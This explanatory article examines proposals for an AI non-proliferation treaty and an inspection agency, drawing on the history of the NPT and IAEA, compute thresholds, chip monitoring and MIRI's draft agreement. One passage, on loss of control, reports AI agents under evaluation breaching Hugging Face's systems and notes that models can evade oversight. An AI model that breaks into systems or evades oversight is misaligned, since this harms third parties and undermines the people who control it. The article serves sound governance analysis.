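# An AI non-proliferation treaty and an AI verification agency: how the two would relate

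## What are an AI non-proliferation treaty and a verification agency?

An AI non-proliferation treaty is a proposed agreement in which states would agree not to build, or not to spread, specified kinds of dangerous artificial intelligence or the chips needed to build them. A verification agency is an international body that checks whether states keep an agreement and reports what it finds. Neither existed for AI in early December 2026. The researchers and campaign groups who propose them borrow from nuclear arms control, which has both. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 to inspect nuclear facilities and promote peaceful nuclear energy.

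The treaty sets out what is forbidden, and the agency checks whether anyone is doing it. Without inspectors, each party has to guess what the others are doing. Inspectors can work without a treaty, but they can examine only what a state has agreed to show them for some other reason, such as to meet a condition of buying equipment.

### Why proposers want both

Suppose two rival states would each prefer that neither built superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, but each fears stopping while the other continues in secret. To use invented figures, say a government values a joint halt at 10, a continued race at 6, and being the only one to stop at 0. It should then stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival has really stopped is above 60 per cent. If being the only one to stop would be a disaster, worth −10 instead of 0, that threshold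 rises to 80 per cent. Inspection can give the government this confidence, but a promise adds little because a state that planned to cheat would make the same promise.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. They estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Their draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, therefore combines limits on AI development with checks that the United States and China could each trust. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise describes a need for "justified confidence in compliance" among countries that do not trust each other to police themselves.

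Some governments might keep developing AI even if they were certain that their rivals had stopped, because they want to win. Information alone will not stop these governments, so a treaty would also have to penalize cheating or reward compliance. The inspectors' reports would matter because they would trigger those penalties or rewards.

Domestic law cannot easily replace a treaty. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals made since 2023, give the usual reasons: the supply chain for AI hardware crosses borders, the harm does too, and competing states may neglect safety. Better inspection methods might help bring about a treaty, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that effective verification has prompted agreements in the past.

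### The dangers, and how far experts dispute them

Much of the case for a treaty rests on the risk of losing control of AI. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably steer, limit or stop an AI system that acts on its own. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts. The paper examines an incident from the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had come together in a real system. The panel does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not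 take the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also cautions that the evidence so far concerns component capabilities, such as evading oversight, and does not establish that current systems can cause full loss of control. Experts disagree widely about the risk, according to a summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Some call loss of control implausible, and others think it likely enough to matter. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

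There is more evidence about the other danger, misuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after their tests had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies' security analyses also indicate that malicious actors, some associated with states, use AI tools in cyber operations. More recently, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from biosecurity experts that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse. How much damage such help would do in practice is still disputed.

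The treaty a government should want depends on whether it worries more about losing control of AI or about people misusing it. If a superintelligence would escape control no matter who built it, restricting it to careful developers would not help, so the rule has to cover everyone. Misuse depends on who holds the system, so a government worried mainly about terrorists or hostile states could settle for keeping it away from them. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that misuse might cause, but not a permanent loss of control. They add that people who do not share their fear of misaligned AI might still support a halt because it would reduce other risks.

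### What a treaty could regulate

Developers train a modern AI model with an automated process that runs over large amounts of data and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. Engineers don't write the model's behaviour line by line. Training is the expensive step, and most treaty proposals apply their rules to it.

Training an AI model produces its model weights, which are numbers stored in computer files. Leading models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model can use it without repeating the training. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no practical way to recall every copy.

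Training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of specialised processors called AI chips. The chip commonly used for comparison is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few firms can make such chips. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each item on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

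Operators put the chips in data centres, buildings with the power and cooling to run them in large numbers. Belfield projected that, if past growth continued, the biggest training run of 2030 would need 5 gigawatts of electricity, about the demand of a city of a million people. Such a building is hard to hide, which is much of why proposers think AI development can be inspected.

A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as having "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order required reporting above 10²⁶. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues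 would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Belfield puts the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect proxy for how dangerous the model is. It is useful because regulators can know it before training begins, whereas they often learn what a model can do only afterwards. But as algorithms improve, developers get more capability from the same computation, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models. A 2023 treaty proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would have the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

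### Three meanings of non-proliferation

In its strictest use, "non-proliferation" means that nobody builds the system. The draft by Scher and colleagues is of this kind, and Miotti (2026) made a new appeal for such a ban in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. The name is slightly odd, because the NPT recognised five states that already had nuclear weapons and sought to stop others from getting them, while a ban on superintelligence would bind the leading states as tightly as the rest. The ban has to cover training everywhere, and probably some research as well, because a better algorithm can replace additional chips.

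Others mean that no new state or group should acquire a dangerous system, regardless of who already has one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a strategy by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that would keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", partly by securing model weights. That strategy is a plan for American national security, not a treaty. The nearest treaty version in the review is "NPT+", from Emery-Xu and colleagues, which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms for its use and shared benefits. Rules of this kind have to deal with the theft, sale and publication of weights. Hatz reports that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. This is a serious gap in the analogy, because a published file can reach any number of users at once. An anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial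 Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, thought containment infeasible once dangerous capabilities had spread.

A chip rule applies at an earlier stage, to the hardware needed to build AI. Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only states that regulated frontier AI to an internationally certified standard could import advanced chips. States that met the standard could continue building AI.

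These rules would apply differently to a company in an approved country that buys its chips lawfully, trains the largest model yet made, and publishes the weights a year later. If the treaty bans building such models, the company is in breach once its training passes the limit, and inspectors need to know what the chips in its data centre are doing. If the treaty only bans spreading them, the training is lawful but publishing the weights is a breach, so inspectors need to check beforehand how well the company guards its files. Under a chip agreement, there might be no breach, provided that the country's own regulation met the standard. Inspectors would trace chip shipments and check national regulators. "An NPT for AI" could describe any of the three, though Belfield uses the phrase for the chip agreement.

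### From an "IAEA for AI" to draft treaties

Public discussion in 2023 centred on the agency. That year Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international oversight body for superintelligence similar to the IAEA. According to Belfield, those who took up the idea included the Pope, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions. They also cautioned that states had lately tended to extend existing norms and organisations instead of founding new ones.

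Critics objected that governments did not agree about the dangers of AI as they had about nuclear weapons, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA was itself a failure. Belfield concedes that the calls of 2023 lacked a substantive plan, but denies that the IAEA failed and expects tests of new models to narrow the disagreement about risk. In response to the objection about software, Belfield argues that inspectors can monitor the enormous amounts of equipment and energy needed to train a frontier model. This is a good reply for training, but a much weaker one for a finished model, which is just a file.

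The label also covered more than inspection. The IAEA promotes nuclear technology as well as developing safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that guard against forbidden uses. Belfield would similarly have an AI agency spread the benefits of frontier AI and check that states develop it safely. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the technical body coordinates restrictions and verification. An agency that also promotes AI would fit poorly with a treaty that halts AI's advance.

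Treaty proposals developed alongside these plans. In late 2023, Miotti and Wasil proposed a treaty that would have capped training computation worldwide. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed one that would require strict oversight above a compute threshold and allow a network of national AI safety institutes to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. That November, Scher and colleagues published the full text of an example agreement, with commentary, and acknowledged that the political will to adopt it did not yet exist.

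Some diplomats still find the nuclear comparison appealing. In September 2026, a candidate to lead the United Nations used it in calling for AI regulation (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI controls, reports that at the UN meetings the following week, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. It also reports that President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

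Governments that wanted a binding regime would first have to decide what each instrument should contain, including which kind of non-proliferation the treaty imposes and what the agency's inspectors may demand to see. They would also have to choose between a single text that creates both the prohibition and the agency, and two linked texts, as in the nuclear case, where the agency is older than the treaty. The founding process, in which states negotiate and adopt the texts, could produce both instruments at one conference or years apart. An agency founded early could begin testing inspection methods before states had agreed on a ban, but it might never get a ban to enforce. If the same negotiators have to produce both instruments, a deadlock over either one can delay the other.

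## How are the nuclear treaty and the nuclear agency joined?

Governments negotiated the IAEA and the NPT about ten years apart and for different purposes. They then connected the two through one article of the treaty and a series of agreements with individual states. The IAEA came first, and its founders meant it chiefly to share nuclear technology. They could not have designed it to police a ban on spreading nuclear weapons, because no such ban existed yet.

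### The agency, 1953 to 1957

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. The Soviet Union had already rejected a far more ambitious American plan, the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international ownership. Eisenhower asked the nuclear powers only to each give some of their uranium and other fissionable material, which fuels reactors and bombs, to an agency that would store it and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The material they gave would no longer be available for bombs, but no government would have to disarm.

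The Soviet Union at first wanted a pledge against using nuclear weapons before it would discuss the idea, so the United States began drafting with its allies and with countries that produced uranium. The Soviet Union joined later, and a group of twelve states finished the draft in Washington in the spring of 1956. About eighty states met in New York that autumn and adopted the Statute unanimously on 23 October. The IAEA (1956) Statute needed ratification by eighteen states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. The IAEA therefore could not start work without most of the countries that then led in nuclear technology.

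Article III of the IAEA Statute provides for safeguards on material, equipment and information that the IAEA supplies or handles. It also lets the IAEA apply safeguards to anything else at the request of the states concerned, such as a sale between two countries or all of one country's nuclear activity. The Statute does not require a member to accept inspections if it receives nothing through the IAEA and does not request safeguards. It also does not forbid members to build nuclear weapons, and the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom all had them when they joined.

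Where safeguards apply, Article XII gives inspectors wide powers, including access "at all times to all places and data", but only so far as these powers are relevant to the project or arrangement in question. The practical limits therefore depend on what each state agrees with the IAEA.

The clause on requests mattered more than the one on supply. The IAEA never became the large store of material that Eisenhower had described, because supplier countries preferred to sell directly to their customers. But they wanted a neutral body to check those sales, and during the 1960s the United States had the IAEA take over many inspections that American officials had been doing. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the IAEA's first safeguards document dates from 1961 and applied to small reactors. A fuller system followed in 1965. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation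 Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints it with its extensions of 1966 and 1968, which added plants that reprocess or manufacture nuclear fuel. By the time a non-proliferation treaty needed inspectors, the IAEA had rules, staff and several years of practice, though only with particular plants and shipments.

### The treaty, 1961 to 1970

In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The detailed bargaining took place in Geneva, in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired jointly. Each produced a draft treaty in 1965. They disagreed mainly about NATO, since the Soviet government wanted to rule out American plans that might have given West Germany a share in controlling nuclear weapons. They settled that dispute by the end of 1966, and in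 August 1967 they submitted identical drafts that left Article III, on inspection, blank.

Six Western European countries already had their own inspectors under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). They did not want the IAEA to displace those inspectors, and the Soviet Union did not want American allies to inspect one another. Governments without nuclear weapons also feared that inspection would burden their industries and expose commercial secrets while the nuclear powers escaped it. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. The superpowers filled in Article III in January 1968. It requires agreements with the IAEA but lets states conclude them jointly. Euratom could therefore negotiate for its members and keep its inspectors, while the IAEA checked their results.

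The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. The IAEA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1970), a circular reproducing the text, gives 5 March 1970 as the date of entry into force. The IAEA had by then existed for more than twelve years, so the treaty's negotiators had not needed to design an inspectorate, set up its governing board or find it a budget. They still had to agree on who would inspect whom, which was among the last issues they resolved.

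### From a treaty duty to a finding of non-compliance

Under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), a country that joins without nuclear weapons gives up the right to make or acquire them (Article II). It must also accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities, wherever it controls them (Article III, paragraph 1). The safeguards must follow the IAEA's Statute, and their purpose is to verify that the country is not diverting material to weapons. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have no such duty, although all have volunteered some civilian plants for inspection.

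A country that joins the treaty must still negotiate a safeguards agreement with the IAEA before inspectors can enter. Under Article III, countries that were parties at the start had 180 days to open talks, and later arrivals must open them by the day they join. In either case, the agreement should enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks.

When the treaty took effect in March 1970, the IAEA had no standard text for the agreements it required. The agency's 1965 system suited individual reactors, but the treaty called for coverage of a whole country. The IAEA's Board of Governors therefore set up a committee, open to all members, which wrote a model agreement in under a year. The IAEA published the model in 1971 as Information Circular 153 (INFCIRC/153). An agreement that follows it is called a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*. Safeguards under the model aim to provide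 timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

Once the agreement is in force, the country sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, normally within about a month or two, along with the designs of its nuclear plants. It must also run a national accounting system and report changes as material arrives, leaves or changes form. The country keeps the accounts and the IAEA audits them, with routine inspections starting from what the country has declared.

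Inspectors then compare the books with the material. In a plant that handles material in bulk, they draw up a balance for each period:

M = B + R − S − E

Here B is the stock at the beginning, R is what the plant received or produced, S is what it shipped or used up, E is the stock that the operator and inspectors measure at the end, and M is the material unaccounted for. In an invented example, a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 36 kg and has 103 kg left, so M is 1 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might make a first bomb. A loss of 1 kg would need an explanation but would be well below that amount.

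The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so even careful bookkeeping cannot show whether 8 kg is missing. Inspectors therefore balance the books more than once a year. They also rely on seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a container or moved something between visits. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the IAEA's totals for 2025 as nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 24,000 verified seals.

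The IAEA cannot watch everything equally closely. Its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains how it divides its effort in countries where it has the fullest access. Analysts list the routes a country could take to obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. If a route would use a secret plant, the estimate includes the time needed to build and run it. The analysts then sort the routes into two years or less, two to five years, and five years or more. Short routes get more inspections, as do routes involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

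An inspector who finds a breach reports it to the IAEA's Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board has 35 member states and, under the Statute, decides such questions by a simple majority of those voting, so no government has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the country to remedy it and must report the case to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. INFCIRC/153 also lets the Board report a country when the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. Without this power, a government could avoid being reported by obstructing inspectors so that they could not prove a breach.

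The IAEA has few penalties of its own. The Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of supplied materials, and the General Conference, in which all members sit, can suspend a persistent offender's privileges. These penalties have little effect on a country that never relied on the IAEA for help. Sanctions or force are matters for the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

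The NPT names no court or committee to decide whether a party has broken it. The Board rules on whether a country has kept its safeguards agreement, and other governments judge for themselves whether it has kept the treaty. The two judgments usually agree, but a country could break the treaty without breaking its safeguards agreement. Article II forbids a country to manufacture a nuclear weapon, and some of that work, such as designing the explosive parts, can be done without the nuclear material that safeguards track.

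### Exports

The second paragraph of Article III also joins the treaty to the IAEA. Every party, including the nuclear powers, promises to supply nuclear material for peaceful use to states without nuclear weapons only if the material is under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment specially designed to process, use or produce such material. Because the rule binds the seller, it also affects buyers that never signed the treaty. A country outside the NPT that wants a reactor from a party has to let the IAEA inspect the fuel that goes into it and the plutonium that comes out.

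The wording was unclear about how much the buyer had to put under safeguards. For two decades, many suppliers required inspection only of what they had sold and what the buyer made from it. A country outside the treaty could then import an inspected reactor while running a second, uninspected one. It therefore got easier terms than a party to the treaty, which had to declare everything. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal association of exporting governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material as a condition of new sales. The group's rules are not a treaty, and its members can waive them by consensus, as they did for India in 2008.

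Article III.2 gives a country with nuclear ambitions a practical reason to accept inspectors, apart from any wish to keep its promises. This incentive works only if the suppliers are few enough to act together and the buyer needs what they sell. Belfield's proposal for AI chips relies on the same conditions.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and checked the declared reactor fuel there. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the IAEA much broader rights to search the country, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had been done at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

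The problem was more in how the IAEA applied the agreement than in its legal scope. INFCIRC/153 covers all of a country's nuclear material, including any it fails to declare. But routine inspections went to agreed points in declared plants, and they tested whether the declaration was accurate but not whether it was complete. The model agreement allowed *special inspections* elsewhere if the IAEA thought it had too little information, but inspectors with access only to declared sites seldom learned anything that would justify one. The IAEA had never used this power to look for a hidden plant.

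The Board made what changes it could without new law. In 1992 it reaffirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared places, and it asked countries to submit designs for new plants before construction began. Inspectors also began taking swabs at declared sites, since a few particles of uranium can reveal what has happened in a building. But the IAEA needed new consent from countries to go further. Arms Control Association's *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* traces the resulting text, the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, to the gaps that secret programmes in Iraq and North Korea had exposed.

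A country can add the Model Additional Protocol to its existing safeguards agreement. The protocol widens what the country must declare to include uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when it uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may go anywhere on such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there. They may also take samples at locations the country has not declared. The country can protect commercial secrets during a visit, and the IAEA may not use its access for systematic searches, so the protocol falls well short of allowing inspection anywhere at any time. But it lets the IAEA follow up a satellite picture, an odd purchase or a tip about a place missing from the declaration.

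Governments made this change without amending either founding text. Amending the Statute requires approval by two-thirds of the members voting at the General Conference, then acceptance by two-thirds of all members. The NPT is even harder to amend, because a majority of all parties must agree, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board. A separate protocol needed only the Board's approval before countries could start signing it, but no country had to sign. On 30 June 2025, 28 years after the Board approved the model, protocols were in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA. Brazil, which enriches uranium, was among the 47 without one.

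The protocol also changes what the IAEA can conclude each year. For a country with only a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA can report that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the country also has the protocol, and the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared material or diversion, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the Board in June 2026, put the number of such countries at 75. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63, nearly half of the countries with both texts in force, so accepting the protocol does not immediately bring the broader conclusion.

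### The US-Saudi agreement

A nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia shows what the choice means in practice. American law requires a formal agreement, called a *123 agreement* after a section of the Atomic Energy Act, before significant nuclear exports to another country. Robles (2026), in *U.S., Saudi Arabia sign civil nuclear deal*, reported that the two countries signed one in July. American lawmakers had yet to approve it in November 2026. These agreements rarely attract attention, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) singled this one out because it reportedly would not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol or to renounce enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, the two routes to bomb material.

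In place of the Additional Protocol, the United States and Saudi Arabia drafted a special safeguards arrangement and sent it to the IAEA's Board for approval. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*, a Reuters report of 18 November, reports that any enrichment or reprocessing would have to take place on a "covered site". Inspectors could enter any part of such a site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there. These notice periods match the protocol's but, unlike the protocol, the arrangement gives inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites, as FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out.

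Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, called the result "very satisfactory" for this agreement but acknowledged that the protocol gives more access. Reuters noted that Grossi was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least not to oppose him. The Arms Control Association (2026), an advocacy group, finds the refusal of the protocol especially troubling because Saudi officials have threatened to match any Iranian nuclear weapon. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) takes a middle position.

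The arrangement is a real improvement at the places it covers, but it would do little against a programme like Iraq's. The IAEA would still have its old and seldom-used right to request a special inspection. The arrangement does not breach the NPT. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, so Article III.2 permits the exports, and no treaty obliges a buyer to accept the protocol. The United States had long pressed customers seeking a 123 agreement to accept it. Because the protocol is optional, its spread depends largely on whether exporters insist on it.

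### Members outside the treaty, and parties without agreements

India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the IAEA but have never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons. They accept inspection only of particular plants and materials, mostly ones imported on condition of inspection or, in India's case, offered as part of the 2008 exemption. Safeguards do not cover their weapons programmes. India also regularly sits on the Board of Governors, because the Statute reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. It therefore votes on whether other countries have kept the kind of agreement that it refuses to accept itself.

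The three countries stayed out of the NPT because they wanted to keep the option of nuclear weapons, so this gap is not wholly the result of having two instruments. They would presumably have rejected a single text that contained both the ban and the inspections, and the IAEA might then have had no role in them at all. Because the treaty and the agency are separate, the IAEA still inspects some of their reactors and their governments still take part in the agency.

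A state can also be a party to the NPT without belonging to the IAEA. It can conclude a safeguards agreement with the agency without joining it, and North Korea was still a party to the treaty when it left the agency in 1994.

The separate agreements have also caused delays. At the end of June 2025, IAEA records showed that three NPT parties without nuclear weapons had not brought a comprehensive agreement into force. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four countries without one at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan, which is not in the NPT. Guinea and Somalia brought agreements into force in 2026, according to the EEAS statement. That appears to leave only Equatorial Guinea, whose agreement the Board had already approved. Somalia joined the treaty in 1970, so its agreement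 was due by about 1972 under the timetable in Article III.

These countries have almost no nuclear activity, and their lateness has probably endangered nobody. Missing the deadline is more serious when a country has a reactor. North Korea had one when it joined the NPT in 1985, and it then went more than six years without a safeguards agreement in force. The NPT sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Article III.2 makes it harder for a late country to import nuclear material, but this matters only if the country wants to import some.

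Even an agreement that has entered into force may give inspectors very little to do. Since the 1970s the IAEA has offered countries with hardly any nuclear material a *small quantities protocol*, which suspends most of the usual procedures. The original version suspended both the initial report and the IAEA's right to verify, so the IAEA had to take the country's word that it qualified. In 2005 the Board judged this a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each country had to agree to the change separately. According to IAEA figures, 15 countries still had the original version in 2024, and the number had fallen to 13 by mid-2025. The IAEA no longer draws any annual conclusion about them. Saudi Arabia also had the original version until 2024, when it gave up its protocol and so accepted the full procedures of its agreement for the first time.

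## What do the single-treaty drafts for AI contain?

The NPT's negotiators could leave inspection to the IAEA. AI has no such agency, so several draft treaties would create the prohibition and the inspectors in one text. The most detailed is the agreement that Scher and colleagues published for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes the fifteen-article agreement as a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. Scher and colleagues call the agreement's numbers best guesses and expect that real governments would divide its contents among several agreements.

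### The ban and the training limits

Article I bans parties from developing or deploying superintelligence and requires them to stop anyone on their territory from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for this ability, and a positive result would come too late. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its training limits aims at superintelligence, so a company that broke a limit could not defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose.

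The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those above 10²². It also limits additional training of a finished model to 10²³ FLOP, including any model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many. Parties could not stop people from using those models, but under this limit they could stop anyone from substantially improving them in a large data centre.

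Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. Its government first reports the run to the agreement's technical body and gives that body supervised access to all the code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China, both present at the data centre, must then each approve the run in writing. They check that the code uses only methods from an approved list, so that the run cannot benefit from forbidden research. During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model's abilities look dangerous. The body can also exempt work it considers safe, such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless the United States or China objects.

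The treaty would let people keep using existing AI. In August 2025 the authors judged that existing models were not obviously capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. If a model could do that, they write, a treaty would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it, which would require more intrusive monitoring. This permission therefore depends on the judgement still being right when governments sign.

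### Finding and watching the chips

Articles V to VII deal with hardware, because the training limits would have little effect unless someone knew where the chips were. They apply to any *covered chip cluster*, which the draft defines as a group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days after the agreement took effect, each party would have to find all such clusters in its territory, bring them into declared facilities and give the technical body a register of them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. Companies would still own their chips, but some small clusters would have to move to a larger site, where the owners could use them remotely.

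The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. The time a cluster needs for a training run is

t = C / (n × s × u)

where C is the computation the run requires, n the number of chips, s the top speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed, they reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could thus evade the approval rule fairly easily, but would need great patience to break the ban.

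By the same formula, a large site with 100,000 H100s working equally efficiently would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. An inspector who visited once a month would probably miss it. The draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters and requires operators to switch off any chips whose use the technical body cannot check.

Monitoring also covers new chips, starting at the factory, and a factory that inspectors cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. Sales of chips between parties would normally go ahead. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a country might join the treaty, build chip factories and then leave. Most of the leading AI chips come from Taiwan, whose status makes signing the treaty difficult. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United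 States, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

### Who would run the agreement

MIRI's drafts propose two quite different agencies. The November text sets up an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries an undated version with a broader membership. Its Article III would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA).

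*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, structures the ISIA like a UN-style organisation. All parties sit in a Conference of the Parties, which meets at least once a year. The 15-seat Executive Council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for countries that the Conference elects by region for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat does the daily work. The rule on exemptions in the table below comes from the draft's training article.

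| Decision | ISIA version | November 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Overall policy and budget | Conference of the Parties, one vote each | United States and China must agree |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the Council | United States and China must agree |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two-thirds of the Council | United States and China must agree |
| Changing a training threshold | Council majority, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | Technical body proposes; either country can veto |
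| Exempting a type of training | Two-thirds of the Council | Technical body decides; either country can veto |
| Paying for the agency | All parties, on a scale based on UN dues | Council members |

In both versions, the Director-General can change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This emergency power matters because a new training method could make a threshold obsolete before diplomats can meet.

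Under the ISIA, no country has a veto. Ten members make a quorum, so if only ten attend and all vote, six can change the limit for the whole world. The United States and China could both lose such a vote. The November text prevents this by giving other parties no vote. They can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees. Scher and colleagues argue that the small Council reflects where power over AI lies and keeps the agreement easy to adjust, though they leave room for the Council to grow.

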